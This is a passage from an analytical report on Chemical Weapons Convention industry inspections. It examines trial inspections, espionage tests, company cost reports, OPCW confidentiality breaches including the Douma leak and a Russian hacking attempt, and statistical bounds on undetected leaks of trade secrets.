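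A West German trial tested inspection in a harder case, a plant that made many products in the same equipment. Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical later told senators that an inspector at such a plant would learn the whole recipe. According to the West German government's account (Conference on Disarmament, 1989), the plant made a simple Schedule 2 chemical, an ingredient for drugs, pigments and resins, in short runs totaling a few weeks a year. The rest of the year, it made about 30 other products.

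Government experts acted as the international inspectors. They visited the firm on 24 January 1989 to agree on rules, and five of them returned on 9 February for a one-day inspection. The firm did not have to reveal the temperature, pressure, additives or duration of the reaction. The inspectors could read documents about quantities, but these stayed locked up at the plant. Staff covered the names of suppliers and customers in the sales and purchase records, and the reaction conditions in the plant's logbook.

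The inspectors compared the declared output with purchases, sales, stocks and the yield of individual batches. They also measured the contents of a storage tank and watched the firm's staff test samples in three laboratories. The inspectors mixed the samples and had the mixture checked for a few substances that could indicate chemical weapons but had no place in this firm's process. A clean result meant that the samples contained no listed weapon, and interpreting it didn't require knowing the firm's recipe.

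The declared quantities matched, and the tests found no trace of a Schedule 1 chemical. The inspectors were satisfied without seeing the reaction conditions, which is good evidence against Johnson's claim that an inspection would expose everything. But the firm was not trying to hide a weapon, so the trial does not show that inspectors under the same limits would have caught a firm that was.

The West German experts also doubted that their method would work everywhere. They trusted the firm's records because a large chemical company produces so many interlocking documents that it would struggle to falsify them all. They warned that this reasoning does not apply to smaller firms or isolated production units. A small firm like Dixie might therefore have to show inspectors more than this plant did. The experts also found it difficult to follow a product through equipment that staff could connect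 to different tanks and pipes, and they noted that a large company might make the same chemical elsewhere on the site.

### What an engineer learned when his job was to spy

Officials at Monsanto's Louisiana plant tested whether an inspection could be used for espionage. They added a Monsanto chemical engineer who did not know how the plant operated to the inspection team, and asked him to gather as much valuable information as he could. He examined the equipment and plant records and, according to OTA, worked out enough about the production process to save a competitor significant development time and money.

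This is the most worrying result of the commercial trials, particularly because the officials were testing managed access at the time. But the engineer had advantages that a real inspector would lack. He had no inspection duties, so he could concentrate on spying for two and a half days, and he was under looser supervision than the rest of the team. He was also a Monsanto employee and may have known how the company usually designed its plants. A real inspector at a Schedule 3 plant has only 24 hours on site and must spend much of that time checking the declaration.

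A company planning to spy through an inspection would also need a contact on the team that visited the right plant, and the contact would have to know what to look for. OTA thought that bribing or hiring one of the plant's employees would almost certainly be easier. That argument is weaker for an inspector who finds something valuable by chance and sells it later, since he would not need to plan anything in advance. OTA also considered this possibility, as well as the possibility that inspectors might accidentally reveal secrets when discussing their work with each other.

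The engineer succeeded by looking and reading, without any chemical tests. OTA thought production records arguably posed the greatest risk. Records and instruments are fairly easy to protect. The West German firm covered the reaction conditions in its logbook and still satisfied the inspectors, and a piece of tape over a gauge can sometimes replace an expensive cover. The layout of a whole production line is harder to hide.

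### What the Livermore laboratory found in samples

In 1997 Bailey gave the Senate Foreign Relations Committee evidence of a different risk, that treaty inspections could be used for espionage. She quoted a paper by Ray McGuire, a chemist at Livermore, about mock inspections by the US government in which scientists collected material at sensitive sites and analysed it. She concluded that this kind of spying would be "easy, effective, and all but impossible to detect".

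In one early experiment, scientists collected material at a site that made rocket propellant, but only outside the buildings, from a few feet to a few metres away. The laboratory could easily tell that the site made propellant, and usually whether it was for long-range strategic missiles or shorter-range tactical ones. It also identified some key ingredients of secret formulas, though not the exact formulas. In three more collections, one of them inside buildings, the scientists identified the materials the site was processing and some details of the process. All four exercises disclosed classified information.

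These results are weak evidence about ordinary treaty inspections. McGuire explained that the laboratory had to combine several methods of analysis to get them, and that many of these methods would not be relevant to CWC inspections. The secrets were also military. Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, distinguished the danger to business secrets from the danger to national security, and the propellant tests mainly concern national security.

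McGuire's results from two industrial chemical plants are more relevant. At one, the tests could detect a batch of a certain chemical at least three weeks after production ended. He accepted that this might not be worth much to a competitor. At the other, the tests identified the product and some details of the process, including intermediate chemicals. McGuire considered this information commercially valuable. The scientists again worked with material from outside the buildings, and they needed only a gas chromatograph–mass spectrometer, the same type of instrument that inspectors use to separate a mixture and identify the chemicals in it.

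The second industrial test shows that an inspector with normal equipment could learn part of a company's process, but not how likely this is. Bailey presented two industrial plants without saying how the government had chosen them or whether similar tests elsewhere had found nothing. The scientists were also looking for secrets, as the Monsanto engineer had been. To estimate how often inspections leak information, researchers would have needed to ask inspectors what they had learned from a large number of ordinary inspections, which neither McGuire's tests nor the Monsanto trial did.

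Even if an analysis identifies an intermediate chemical and reveals the route a company takes to its product, a competitor may still not know the temperatures, timing or purification steps that make the route profitable. The Monsanto engineer may have found more of these details than the Livermore chemists did, because he could read the plant's records.

### Whether restricted software and escorts solve the problem

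One way to reduce the risk is to restrict what the instrument shows its operator. Normally it displays data on every chemical it detects, and a computer compares the data with a library of known substances. "Blinded" software makes the comparison but hides the data, so the operator sees only whether the sample contains chemicals that the treaty controls. If the sample also contained a company's secret ingredient, the inspector would not learn about it.

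OTA identified two weaknesses in this method. First, the computer gives only a probability that two substances match, so an analyst usually has to look at the underlying data to decide whether a likely match is real. Second, the software cannot recognise a new chemical weapon that is not in its library. An unrestricted instrument could not identify the new weapon either, but an experienced analyst might find its data suspicious. Restricted software therefore protects companies partly by making some violations harder to find.

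Some experts also worried that an instrument might secretly store the full data for someone to read later. OTA recommended that the OPCW certify and maintain the instruments, that the host country check them on arrival, and that no stored data leave the site without the plant's permission.

A company can also limit which samples go into the instrument. OTA gave the example of a process that depends on a secret catalyst. The plant could offer inspectors samples of the raw material and the finished product, but not of the mixture in between, which contains the catalyst. This works if the inspectors can find another way to rule out a weapon.

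Bailey told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that such precautions would not be enough. Livermore's research had shown that traces of a sample remain in the instrument even after thorough cleaning, so somebody could recover them after the inspection. To prevent this, a company would have to buy and keep all the parts that had touched the sample, which would cost about $15,000 per inspection. An inspector could also secretly collect material and have it analysed elsewhere, without restricted software.

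William Reinsch of the Commerce Department replied that the Defense Department's inspection agency had studied the instruments and developed procedures for escorts so that inspectors received only appropriate information. He also pointed to managed access, but Bailey answered that it could not prevent the loss of secrets, because the propellant samples had come from outside the building.

Reinsch dealt well with the risk that an honest inspector would see too much, but less well with the risk that an inspector would steal secrets. Escorts make secret sampling riskier, but they cannot watch every movement. Still, contractors, delivery drivers and waste collectors can also reach material outside a building. At a busy chemical plant, a few inspectors add little to the number of outsiders who already come and go. Bailey's argument is stronger for a closed military site, where foreign visitors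 are rare. She was mainly concerned with challenge inspections, which could reach such sites, including her own laboratory.

The leftover traces are a smaller problem, because a company can pay to keep the used parts. The OPCW took samples in only six industry inspections in 2024. At Bailey's 1997 price of $15,000 per inspection, keeping the parts every time would have cost about $90,000 worldwide. A small firm might be annoyed at having to pay $15,000, but governments could easily cover the cost.

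### How often inspectors have taken samples

Bailey assumed that challenge inspections would rely on samples. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, and for years inspectors rarely took samples during routine inspections. By February 2006, nearly nine years after the treaty came into force, they had taken samples at only two industry inspections worldwide, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Both times the host country had asked for the sampling. Neither inspection was in the United States, which had by then hosted 67 industry inspections.

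The bureau expected inspectors to take samples more routinely at Schedule 2 plants. It had arranged for chemists from the Defense and Energy departments to help American plants if inspectors requested a sample, and it was telling companies about restricted software. The OPCW's trial of sampling at Schedule 2 sites ran from September 2006 to March 2008. Sampling has become more common since then, but the six cases in 2024 were only 3% of that year's industry inspections.

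Most inspected companies never face the official sampling that worried critics. Because sampling is rare, there have been few opportunities for a sample to expose a secret, so the absence of a known scandal would not prove that sampling is safe. Companies considering a similar system, including AI developers, could not safely assume that frequent sampling would be equally harmless.

Rare sampling also makes the inspections less thorough. OTA warned that a government willing to ignore safety and replace corroded equipment could make chemical weapons in an ordinary plant, where inspectors might see nothing unusual. Chemical traces could then be the best evidence. McGuire found that a batch remained detectable for three weeks. This is a risk for companies with secrets, but it also means that a government could not count on hiding production by stopping just before inspectors arrived, if they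 took a sample.

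## What inspections have cost companies

The cost reports that American companies must file after each inspection are the best evidence on whether the forecasts of 1997 came true, though they may not break costs down. According to the eCFR's *Report of inspection-related costs*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations, companies should list the costs of staff time, producing records and any shutdown of production separately if they can, but they only have to give a total.

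### What the first seven companies counted

OPCW inspectors first visited an American industrial plant in May 2000. Diplomats were then negotiating inspections for biological weapons that would have covered drug companies, and a House subcommittee asked Congress's auditors how the chemical companies had fared. In *Experience of U.S. Industry With Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections*, Brock (2000) reported that costs for the first seven companies ranged from $6,000 to $107,000. The auditors could not check these figures, and three of the companies had not yet reported to the Commerce Department.

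Much of that range came from differences in what companies counted. The department had not told them what to include, so each decided for itself. One counted everything it had spent on complying with the regulations, including its first declaration and briefing executives at headquarters after the inspection. Another added a practice inspection it had held before it knew the inspectors were coming. Others started counting when the government notified them and stopped when the inspectors left. Two companies listed only labour and travel, while others added conference rooms, photocopiers and deliveries. Most included employee benefits in their labour costs, but one did not.

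Some of the differences in cost were real. Two companies hired outside lawyers, and one trained the staff who might meet an inspector. One suspended operations for safety reasons and included an estimate of the lost business in its costs. The other six kept running, which is mildly reassuring, but seven companies are too few to show how often shutdowns happen.

All the plants inspected by that September used or made Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals, which bring the longest inspections, so Brock expected visits to other plants to cost less. The survey is therefore a better guide to how expensive an inspection could be than to what a typical one costs. Even with generous accounting, no company reported more than $107,000.

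### How the average fell and then rose

Before inspections began, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration (later the Bureau of Industry and Security) forecast that each inspection would cost a company $54,172. The forecast, published in *Assessment of the Costs and Benefits of BXA Regulation* (1999), was based on mock inspections at one Schedule 1 and one Schedule 2 plant. The bureau's 2006 bulletin for companies put the average at about $24,000 after 67 inspections, 55% less than the forecast.

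Later averages come from filings in which American agencies justify their forms to the White House budget office. The table gives them in 2025 dollars, adjusted with the US consumer price index and rounded to the nearest thousand. Fiscal years run from October to September.

| Period | Inspections | Average cost to company | In 2025 dollars | Cost to US government per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
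| Forecast of 1999 | 2 mock inspections | $54,172 | $103,000 | $110,240 |
| May 2000 to February 2006 | 67 | About $24,000 | $39,000 | Not stated |
| Fiscal 2009 | 21 | $9,743 | $15,000 | $24,118 |
| Fiscal 2012 | 19 | $8,514 | $12,000 | $20,625 |
| Fiscal 2015 | 14 | $7,218 | $10,000 | $15,686 |
| Fiscal 2018 | 21 | $7,017 | $9,000 | $18,343 |
| 2025 filing, year not stated | 21 | $11,928 | $12,000 | $24,731 |

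The average cost halved in ordinary dollars between the 2006 and 2025 figures, and fell by about 70% after inflation, partly because inspectors started visiting different plants. In 2000 nearly all American inspections were first visits to Schedule 2 sites. By 2005, 70% were at Schedule 3 sites, where visits are much shorter. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms*, filed in 2019, gives four to five days as a possible length for a Schedule 2 inspection and two days as typical for a discrete organic chemical plant. It does not cover Schedule 3 sites.

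If company costs rise in proportion to inspector-days, switching entirely from Schedule 2 inspections (about 18 inspector-days each in 2024) to discrete organic chemical inspections (about 8) would cut the average cost by roughly 56%. The average actually fell by about 77% after inflation between the 2006 and 2018 figures, and both figures cover more than one kind of plant. Lighter inspections probably explain much of the fall, but something else must have contributed.

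Experience is the obvious explanation for the saving, although the government had most of it. A plant that hosts one inspection in thirty years has little chance to improve. The bureau's staff attended every inspection, and by February 2006 they had also made 81 visits to help companies prepare. During the first eighteen months they argued with the OPCW's inspectors about how much of a site the inspectors could see, but they later settled these disputes. The bureau credited part of the saving to its cooperation with industry, which is plausible, although it was judging its own work.

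The 1999 forecast included the work of supplying information for a facility agreement, but that work also mostly disappeared. By 2025 the government had approved only two such agreements for American plants.

The recent rise in the average cost is harder to interpret, because there are so few inspections that a single expensive one could explain it. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2025 version of the *Supporting Statement*, the average is 70% higher than in fiscal 2018, or about a third higher after inflation. If 20 plants had paid the 2018 average and one had paid $110,000, about as much as the most expensive of the first seven inspections, the average would have been almost exactly the same as the reported one.

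The 2025 filing also does not state which year its costs come from. It lists 21 inspections and 64 Schedule 2, 86 Schedule 3 and 363 full discrete organic chemical declarations, the same counts as in the 2019 filing. The bureau probably reused them. The average cost did change, so it presumably comes from newer company reports, but it is weak evidence of a trend.

### Why one filing implies two different costs

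The 2025 filing also contains a higher estimate, based on 577 hours of company staff time per inspection at $56.52 an hour. That works out to about $32,600, nearly three times the $11,928 that companies reported on average.

The 577 hours come from the same two mock inspections as the 1999 forecast, which put the figure at 576.33. The bureau rounded this up and has used it in every filing since at least 2009. It describes the figure as an average of hours that companies reported, but the filings' footnotes give the mock inspections as the source. One was at a Schedule 1 plant and the other at a Schedule 2 plant, and the United States now has no declared industrial Schedule 1 plants.

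The $56.52 is the hourly pay of a federal civil servant at the first step of grade GS-13, a fairly senior level. The Bureau of Industry and Security uses it as a stand-in for what chemical companies pay their staff. It leaves out benefits and overheads, for which the bureau's staff added 20% in the 2009 filing.

The $11,928 comes from the companies' reports, so it reflects real inspections, but it is inconsistent with 577 hours of work. In fiscal 2018, the reported average would have meant paying staff about $12 an hour, which is not believable for the engineers, managers and lawyers who deal with inspectors. At the bureau's own wage, $11,928 would pay for about 211 hours, or roughly five weeks of one person's time.

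The reported average is the better guide, though it may be somewhat low, because a company that never charges its managers' time to particular tasks might leave some of that time out. One of the first seven companies told the auditors that setting up a separate cost code for such a rare event would waste money. A sensible range for the cost of a typical recent inspection is $12,000 to $33,000, and the true figure is probably nearer the low end.

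### Declarations and the government's bill

Companies also spend time on declarations, whether or not an inspector comes. The 2025 filing puts this work at 3,698 hours a year for the whole American industry, or about $209,000 at the wage the bureau uses. A full declaration for a discrete organic chemical plant takes 5.3 hours, or $300. A Schedule 2 declaration takes 11.9 hours, or about $670.

These figures are based on a trial of the forms with nine companies in the 1990s. Only four tested the discrete organic chemical form, and only two tested the Schedule 3 form. The bureau never timed the Schedule 2 form and estimated its time by scaling up from the shorter form by the number of pages. It later introduced a one-page form for plants where nothing had changed, but estimates that this saves 12 minutes, because nearly all the work is collecting the data.

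The estimate also omits the work of finding out whether the rules apply, which Kevin Kearns of the US Business and Industrial Council had told senators could take hundreds of hours. The Bureau of Industry and Security helped with this, answering 338 requests from companies between 2000 and early 2006 about whether the treaty covered a particular chemical. Keeping records seems to add little work. The bureau surveyed nine Schedule 2 plants, and all five that replied already kept the records inspectors would want, according to its amendment to the regulations' supporting statement.

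For a discrete organic chemical plant, the annual declaration may cost almost as much as inspections in the long run. One $12,000 inspection every thirty years averages $400 a year, while the declaration costs $300 a year. A Schedule 2 plant inspected every five or six years would pay about $7,000 a year for inspections, based on the older average of $39,000 each in today's money.

The government spends $24,731 on officials' salaries, travel and equipment for each inspection, about twice the cost companies report. In the early years, six to eight officials from the Commerce and Defense departments usually attended, along with an FBI representative, so the escorts could outnumber the inspectors. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its 2012 filing that smaller teams had reduced the cost. The Department of Commerce reported the lowest government figure, $15,686, for fiscal 2015. The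 government also spends about $424,000 a year processing declarations.

If companies had to pay for their own escorts, their bill for an average inspection would triple to about $37,000. A government that wanted to inspect another industry without burdening it would therefore need to pay for escorts as well as inspectors.

All these costs are American, because an American statute created the duty to report them. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2024 on the operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025) counts nine inspections of British industrial sites that year but gives no costs. *Verification*, by India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention, also lists inspections without costs, but notes that escort officers visit a plant beforehand to help prepare the briefing. Costs in Britain, India, Germany or Japan could differ from American ones. Britain,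 for example, sends fewer escorts but asks companies for more data.

### How many plants the treaty turned out to cover

Forecasts of how many businesses the treaty would affect were far too high. In 1996 Spring warned that more than 7,700 American production facilities might have to report or accept inspections. The government's estimate had fallen to about 2,000 companies by the time of the Senate debate, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Final Regulatory Flexibility Analysis* (1999) still used that number, calling it "very rough". In early 2006 the treaty's declaration rules applied to just over 640 plant sites, 97% of which were open to inspection. The number of companies was presumably smaller, since one company can own several sites.

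Jesse Helms cited the most accurate figure in the Senate debate, 668 facilities that expected new obligations, but hardly anyone took it seriously as a forecast. It came from asking the plants, which worked better than estimating from industry statistics.

The estimate was too high partly because nobody knew how many plants the exemptions for food ingredients, plastics and refineries would cover, and partly because the American government read the treaty narrowly. Suppose a site has three plants that make 90, 30 and 10 kilograms a year of a Schedule 2 chemical with a declaration threshold of 100 kilograms. The site makes 130 kilograms in total, but under the American rules it declares nothing, because no single plant exceeds the threshold. The Bureau of Export Administration acknowledged that some other countries required much broader reporting. The American burden is therefore low partly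 because of choices that another government, or the drafters of another treaty, might not make.

Some plants may also have failed to declare, and the 2006 figure would not include them. The bureau was seeking more power at the time to check undeclared sites. But evasion would have to be enormous to close the gap with 7,700.

The number of declared discrete organic chemical sites fell from 650 for 1999 to 554 for 2005. The bureau reported continuing consolidation in the chemical industry, but some plants might have cut production to stay below the threshold. Plants making compounds with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine provide a partial test, because some could cut output below the inspection threshold and still have to declare. According to the bureau's figures, only two to seven of roughly 600 sites a year moved from inspectable to merely declared, and some of them must have had ordinary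 commercial reasons. The figures show no sign of a rush to escape inspection, but they cannot rule out avoidance because they leave out plants that stopped declaring altogether.

### Which forecasts came closest

Dixie Chemical's forecast of up to about $50,000 for one inspection was reasonably accurate. The most expensive of the first seven inspections cost twice that, but it was at a plant with Schedule 1 or 2 chemicals, which Dixie did not have. Later averages were far below $50,000. The OTA range quoted in Ultramar Diamond Shamrock's letter had the same upper limit and was also sound for the early years.

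Sterling Chemicals' estimate was much further off. Its low end, $200,000, is almost double the highest cost that any of the first seven companies reported. Kearns's range of $10,000 to $500,000 was so wide that it was almost certain to include the actual costs, but the cheapest early inspection cost less than $10,000.

Ultramar made the least accurate forecast among the companies. It expected costs of up to $500,000 a year for three refineries, even without inspections. The bureau now estimates that declaration work costs the entire American industry less than half that amount a year, even before adjusting for inflation.

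Spring's figure of $200 million a year for all American business was hundreds of times too high. Adding the reported cost of 21 inspections to the estimated cost of declarations gives about $460,000 a year. Assuming 577 hours per inspection instead gives about $894,000. Neither total includes the time companies spend learning the rules, or any lost trade or leaked secrets. But even if the true direct cost were ten times the lower total, Spring's figure would be more than forty times too high.

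The government also overestimated the cost, expecting 40 inspections a year at $54,172 each, or nearly $2.2 million. The United States hosted about 12 a year up to early 2006 and between 14 and 21 in the later years for which the bureau gave dated figures. The early critics and regulators both wrongly assumed that inspectors would come often and that each visit would resemble one to a high-risk plant.

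Companies seem to have lost interest in arguing about the cost of inspections. When the government proposed its regulations in 1999, 18 respondents sent about 400 comments. The bureau has since invited comments on the paperwork burden in 2009, 2012, 2016, 2019 and 2025, and received none. The lack of comments is weak evidence, and the industry's international council did complain about repeat inspections in 2023. But a company facing a bill like Sterling's $300,000 would have had a good reason to comment.

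### What an inspection costs next to a research budget

The cost of an inspection affects innovation only if it takes money or people away from research. For a hypothetical small specialty maker that spends $600,000 a year on research, an average inspection at $12,000 equals 2% of the annual research budget. For a large plant that spends $30 million, it equals 0.04%. Spread over thirty years, the cost is less than 0.1% of even the small plant's research budget. Costs of that size could not noticeably slow research at either plant.

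An unusually expensive inspection could cause a small firm to lose a project, particularly if the firm had to stop production. The $107,000 that one company reported in 2000 is about $200,000 in today's money, which would be a third of the small plant's annual research budget but a negligible share of the large plant's. The published averages do not separate the cost of shutdowns.

Losing staff time may hurt a small firm more than the money it spends on an inspection. The people who can explain a process to inspectors are often the ones who improve it, and in a firm with three chemists, five weeks of inspection work could delay a new product by a month. The bureau has acknowledged since 1999 that businesses, "particularly small ones", may suffer indirect costs when inspections keep their staff from profitable work, but it has never tried to measure them.

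The published figures also don't show what small firms pay. According to the 1999 analysis, the bureau did not know how many of the affected companies were small. The later filings describe most American chemical plants as large businesses but give no numbers. The companies' letters to the Commerce Department could settle the question if the bureau sorted the costs by company size and type of inspection. Inspections probably burden small firms more heavily, but this has not been measured.

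## Whether inspections have leaked trade secrets

The public record contains no confirmed case of a CWC inspection leaking a company's trade secret. That looks much better than critics such as Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical expected. He had told senators that such a loss was "highly probable" for his company. The lack of confirmed cases is stronger evidence that no secrets leaked if leaks would usually become public.

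### What the first inspected companies said about their secrets

Congress's auditors surveyed the first seven American companies to host inspections and asked about secrets as well as costs. Brock reported that the companies believed they had protected their confidential business information and still satisfied the inspectors. One company moved barrels of unrelated chemicals from the production area to a storeroom that the inspectors would not enter. Another covered sections of pipe that showed which chemicals it was using, and a third covered its procedures manuals. One made sure every control-room screen showed harmless information before it let the inspectors in.

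Some companies also wrote summary sheets of their production figures because the raw data would have revealed too much. A summary is easier to falsify than original records, so inspectors need a way to check it. At plants handling Schedule 2 chemicals, they typically ask for a few individual batch records and compare them with the summary, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Lessons learned from industry inspections*.

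The companies' confidence is only modest evidence that nothing leaked. Brock testified only about four months after the first of these inspections, so the companies had had little time to discover a loss. A rival that learned something useful would have needed much longer to turn it into a product. Although the companies knew what they had covered, they didn't know what the inspectors had noticed and remembered.

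Companies had also worried about their reputations. One industry official's worst case was a small technical error that led to a headline saying the company had failed a chemical weapons inspection. None of the companies reported bad publicity. Some kept quiet about the inspection, including one whose neighbours already objected to having the plant nearby. Others told the community in advance, and one reasoned that hiding the visit would do more damage than explaining it.

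By the end of 2000 the OPCW had carried out about 300 industrial inspections worldwide. The Harvard Sussex Program's *The CWC and the BWC* (2000), an editorial in a journal on chemical and biological weapons, cited the head of the main American chemical trade association as saying that inspected plants had reported only favourably on their dealings with inspectors. The association was not neutral, because it had lobbied for the treaty, but a member that had lost a trade secret would probably have complained to it.

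### How the OPCW protects what its inspectors learn

The OPCW's confidentiality policy (OPCW, 2017) treats information as confidential if the state that supplied it says so, or if the Director-General thinks disclosure could damage that state or the treaty. The Director-General must consider whether disclosure could harm one firm or give another an advantage. The policy defines information broadly enough to include samples and dust, and it warns that even an inspector's clothes could carry information off a site.

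Confidential material is labelled Restricted, Protected or Highly Protected, in rising order of sensitivity. If inspectors come across a secret irrelevant to the inspection, the OPCW must protect it, not pass it on, and dispose of it properly.

According to Brock, the secrecy agreement that every OPCW employee signs lasts for the period of employment plus five years. The OPCW must investigate any alleged breach, and it can discipline the employee and waive immunity. Under American law, American officials can go to prison for wilfully disclosing a company's information. The law also exempts that information from freedom-of-information requests. An FBI representative attended the early inspections in the United States to watch for spying, and the country had used its right to reject individual inspectors to exclude Cuban and Iranian nationals.

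The system is weaker once information reaches other governments. The treaty entitles member states to receive some of what the OPCW collects, and they must keep it confidential. The OPCW asks them every year how they do this, but by mid-2022 only 123 of the 193 members had answered (OPCW 2023). A company whose main competitor had close ties to one of the other 70 governments would have some reason to worry.

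The treaty also set up a Confidentiality Commission to settle disputes about alleged breaches. It handles disputes between member states, or between a state and the OPCW, so an injured company would have to persuade its government to take up the case. Even then, the company might not recover its losses. Before the treaty took effect, experts at the OPCW Preparatory Commission discussed compensation for breaches but left the question for further study.

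There is no public evidence that the Commission has ever heard a real dispute. The list of documents on the OPCW's *Confidentiality Commission* page contains rules, policy decisions, one member's resignation and reports of the first two meetings, but no rulings. The list omits a report from the Commission's 2012 meeting that the OPCW cites elsewhere, so it could also omit a case. Odette Melono, then the OPCW's deputy director-general, told members in her *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2024) that they were well equipped to do their job "if called upon". Her wording suggests, but does not prove, that nobody had yet called on them.

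Governments do not seem to have treated the Commission's work as urgent. According to the OPCW, two of its meetings in the roughly three years before the 2013 review conference had too few members present to take decisions. Governments seriously worried about leaks would presumably have made sure enough members attended.

### What the OPCW's incident counts include

The OPCW has recorded hundreds of breaches of its rules on confidential information. The table combines its reports to the review conferences of 2013, 2018 and 2023 with its annual report for 2024. The first two figures are approximate because the OPCW gave only yearly averages that also included security incidents.

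| Period | Incidents involving confidential information | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 to 2013 | About 36 a year | Almost all from states sending material insecurely |
| 2013 to 2018 | About 20 a year | Almost all from states sending material insecurely |
| Late 2018 to 2022 | 40 in total, including 17 in 2020 | Almost all from states breaking the rules on delivery |
| 2023 | 25 | Handling errors by states |
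| 2024 | 10 | Handling errors by states |

A typical incident is therefore a government official sending a confidential document to The Hague by an insecure route, not an inspector talking about a factory. The OPCW thought the jump in incidents in 2020 might have come from more remote communication during the pandemic, and it credited the fall in 2024 to training. The longer trend is less reliable because the OPCW changed after 2018 how it separated confidentiality incidents from security incidents.

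None of these reports specifies whether any incident involved company data. Some probably did, since governments send the OPCW industrial declarations every year. But a document sent insecurely was not necessarily stolen. The risk would remain even if inspections stopped, because companies would still have to file declarations.

"Almost all" allows for some more serious incidents. The first three rows add up to roughly 320 incidents, so if "almost all" meant 95%, about 16 had some other cause, which the OPCW has not explained. They may all have been trivial, such as a document left on a desk, but one could have been an inspector's leak. The OPCW could largely settle the question by publishing the cause of each incident and whether it involved commercial information.

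The OPCW also keeps classified information for a long time. It told the 2018 review conference, as it had told the previous one, that the amount in storage was a concern because states were not reviewing and declassifying it. A hacker who gained access could find records from many years of inspections.

### The Russian hacking attempt and the Douma leak

In 2018 Dutch military intelligence caught Russian intelligence officers trying to break into the OPCW's network from a car. The Russians had put wifi-hacking equipment in the boot and hidden the antenna under a jacket on the rear shelf. The equipment was running when the Dutch intervened, according to ASDNews' *Netherlands Defence Intelligence and Security Service* (2018).

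The officers were probably not after trade secrets. DutchNews.nl (2018) reported that a laptop seized from them had apparently been used to infiltrate the Malaysian police and judicial authorities. Malaysia was helping to investigate the downing of flight MH17, for which the Netherlands holds Russia responsible. Data on the laptop also pointed to the hacking of the World Anti-Doping Agency, which was investigating Russian sport. Both investigations could embarrass Russia, and the OPCW's findings also mattered to Moscow.

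Even a successful attack might not have reached the most sensitive company files, because the OPCW keeps its higher-risk confidential information on a network with no internet connection. However, its practice seems to have loosened. In 2018 it said its other, less secure network handled only unclassified information. By 2023 it said that network was connected to the internet and held some lower-risk confidential material. It also reported "extremely advanced" attacks aimed specifically at its systems and staff.

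An intruder also got into the OPCW's main building on 3 December 2021. The OPCW was still looking for money to replace the perimeter fence in its annual report for 2024. It did not say whether the intruder took anything.

The best-documented leak came from inside the OPCW. In April 2018 the organisation sent a team to Syria to investigate an alleged chemical attack in the town of Douma. In May 2019 a website published an OPCW inspector's engineering assessment of two gas cylinders found there. The OPCW hired outside investigators, who interviewed 29 people. Its *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) concluded that two former inspectors had committed serious and deliberate breaches.

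One of them, whom the report calls Inspector A, had enlisted university professors to help with his assessment and given them a USB drive. He told them it held only public information, but the investigators found Highly Protected files on it. He also sent drafts from his personal Gmail account. The other, Inspector B, had kept discussing confidential details with OPCW staff after he left. This account comes from the OPCW, whose work both inspectors had challenged, and neither cooperated with the investigation.

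The material the report describes concerned Syria, not any company's secrets. The inspectors' motive was also unusual, since they disagreed with how the OPCW had handled the case. But the episode gives reason to doubt that secrecy agreements are reliable. Both men had signed one, and both had risen to team leader during earlier periods at the organisation. After seven months the investigators still could not establish who had given the assessment to the website. They were investigating only because somebody had published the document, and a person selling a trade secret would not publish it.

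### What no known leak in thousands of inspections can prove

Suppose every inspection has the same small chance, p, of leaking a secret, and every leak becomes known. The chance of seeing no leaks in n inspections is then (1 − p)ⁿ. By statistical convention, we can reject any value of p that makes this chance less than 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper limit for p of about 3/n. After 3,000 inspections without a known leak, the limit is about 1 in 1,000.

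If only some leaks become known, the limit rises in proportion. If one leak in ten becomes known, the limit for 3,000 inspections is the same as it would be for 300 if every leak became known. The table shows the same calculation for the 4,882 inspections that the OPCW had carried out by the end of 2025.

| Share of leaks that become known | Upper limit after 3,000 inspections | Upper limit after 4,882 inspections | Total leaks this would allow |
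|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,630 | 3 |
| One in ten | 1 in 100 | 1 in 163 | 30 |
| One in a hundred | 1 in 10 | 1 in 16 | 300 |

These figures are upper limits, and the true number of leaks could be zero. The last column is the same for both totals because more years without a reported leak lower the highest possible rate of leaks per inspection, but not the number that could have gone unnoticed.

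Even on the middle row's figures, the risk to a single plant is fairly low. A plant that makes discrete organic chemicals and hosts one inspection every thirty years would face at most about a 1 in 4,900 chance of a leak each year. The limit is less reassuring for the plants with the most to lose. Schedule 2 sites, where inspections go deeper, accounted for about a fifth of all inspections in 2024. If that share held throughout, these sites have had about 980 inspections, and the upper limit on their chance of a leak per inspection is 1 in 330 if every leak becomes known, or 1 in 33 if one in ten does.

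More inspections will not improve these figures much. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) supports returning to 241 industry inspections a year. Ten more years at that rate without a known leak would change the figure in the middle row from 1 in 163 to about 1 in 240. Evidence that two leaks in ten become known, rather than one, would immediately change it to about 1 in 330.

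### Whether anyone would notice a leak

Nobody has measured what share of leaks become known, and the calculation depends heavily on it. If one inspection in a hundred leaked a secret, there would have been about 49 leaks so far. If one leak in ten came to light, we would expect to know of about five, and the chance of knowing of none would be less than 1%. If only one in a hundred came to light, that chance would be about 61%. The absence of known cases is therefore strong evidence against frequent leaks if they were clumsy, but almost none if they were skilful.

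Espionage can go undetected, so a critic could accept the table's figures and still believe that inspectors steal secrets. The usual reply, made by OTA, is that a spy has cheaper ways to get the same information, such as bribing a plant employee. The OPCW also chooses which plants to inspect, so a company that wanted a particular rival's process might have to wait decades for a visit, and the host government could then reject the inspector spying for it.

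This is a good reply to the fear that companies will plan thefts through OPCW inspections. It is weaker against a patient government that places someone among the inspectors and collects whatever secrets that person happens to see. It also does not cover inspectors who never intended to spy but later go to work for a competitor.

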